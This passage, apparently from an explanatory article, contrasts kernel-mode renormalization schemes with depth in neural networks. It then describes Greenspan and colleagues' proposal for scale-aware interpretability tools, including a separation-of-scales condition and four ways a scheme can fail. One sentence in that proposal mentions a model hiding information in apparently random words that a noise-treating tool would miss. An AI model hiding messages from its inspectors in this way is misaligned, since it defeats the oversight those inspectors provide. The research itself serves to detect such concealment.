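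| Peraza Coppola and colleagues | Order of kernel modes | Unlearnable output modes | $P/\kappa$ and $U$ | Corrections to the learning curve |
| Howard and colleagues | Distinguishability of parameters | Poorly determined parameters | Distribution of the weights | Which weights one can prune |
| Diffusion models | Noise level | Fine detail of the data | Distribution of the data | Noise level at which the class changes |

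The strongest case against depth as the renormalization scale comes from the kernel modes. Their order separates coarse from fine independently of the network's layers. Removing modes leaves fewer variables and is accompanied by a rescaling step. The aim is to preserve the part of the output that the network can learn, so the observables are also clear. Depth enters only through the kernel, so two very wide networks with different numbers of layers but the same kernel would have the same learning curve.

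But the kernel schemes can't replace the depth flow for every purpose. They describe the output and don't follow a signal through the hidden layers, so an engineer can't use them to predict whether a signal will survive 200 layers of a $\tanh$ network. They also need a known kernel, and the mode order doesn't show which layer of a trained transformer computes what.

### Scale-aware interpretability

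Greenspan and colleagues want to use such scales to build tools for inspecting trained AI systems. One common existing tool, the sparse autoencoder, represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Enlarging the set often splits a broad feature into narrower ones. In Greenspan and colleagues' example, a "scientist" feature splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. This resembles viewing a physical system at finer resolution, but the autoencoder's resolution need not match any scale the network uses.

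Greenspan and colleagues ask for a condition called separation of scales. Given a coarse description of the network, changes confined to the discarded components must not alter a chosen behaviour by more than a known amount $\epsilon$. The usual measures of quality don't ensure this because they are averages. A component that matters for one prompt in a million barely affects the average error, yet it could determine what the model does on that prompt. They mention text in which a model hides information in apparently random words, which a tool that treats the words as noise would miss. They would prefer a strict bound but think a probabilistic one is reasonably achievable.

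They list four reasons why a scheme might fail their test of discarding its fine detail:

- The scheme uses a wrong scaling direction, one that doesn't follow the network's own hierarchy.
- The cutoff doesn't match the resolution at which one observes the components.
- The measure of relevance doesn't match the level of detail that the computation needs.
- A feature is "dangerously irrelevant", meaning that it shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

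The last term comes from physics, where setting certain irrelevant couplings to zero gives wrong answers. All four failures can produce the same symptom, so the test alone may not show which one has occurred. Passing the test on a sample of prompts also doesn't give a worst-case guarantee, which requires a proof or at least a bound that covers the untested prompts.

Greenspan and colleagues propose starting with a toy model of renormalization, a small network trained on data with a known hierarchy, where researchers could work out how features combine across scales. Researchers would then use what they learned to build a general tool for real models. The plan is based on the history of sparse autoencoders, which grew out of a toy model in under a year.

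When they published the proposal in February 2026, they left both parts for future work. They pointed to some early work, including Peraza Coppola and colleagues' theory, Jennifer Lin's hypothesis for identifying features from a kernel measured on the trained network, and Aryeh Brill's code for generating hierarchical data. David Berman and Alexander Stapleton had proposed a scale based on how a language model splits text into tokens. A paper on sparse autoencoders that learn hierarchical features was under review.
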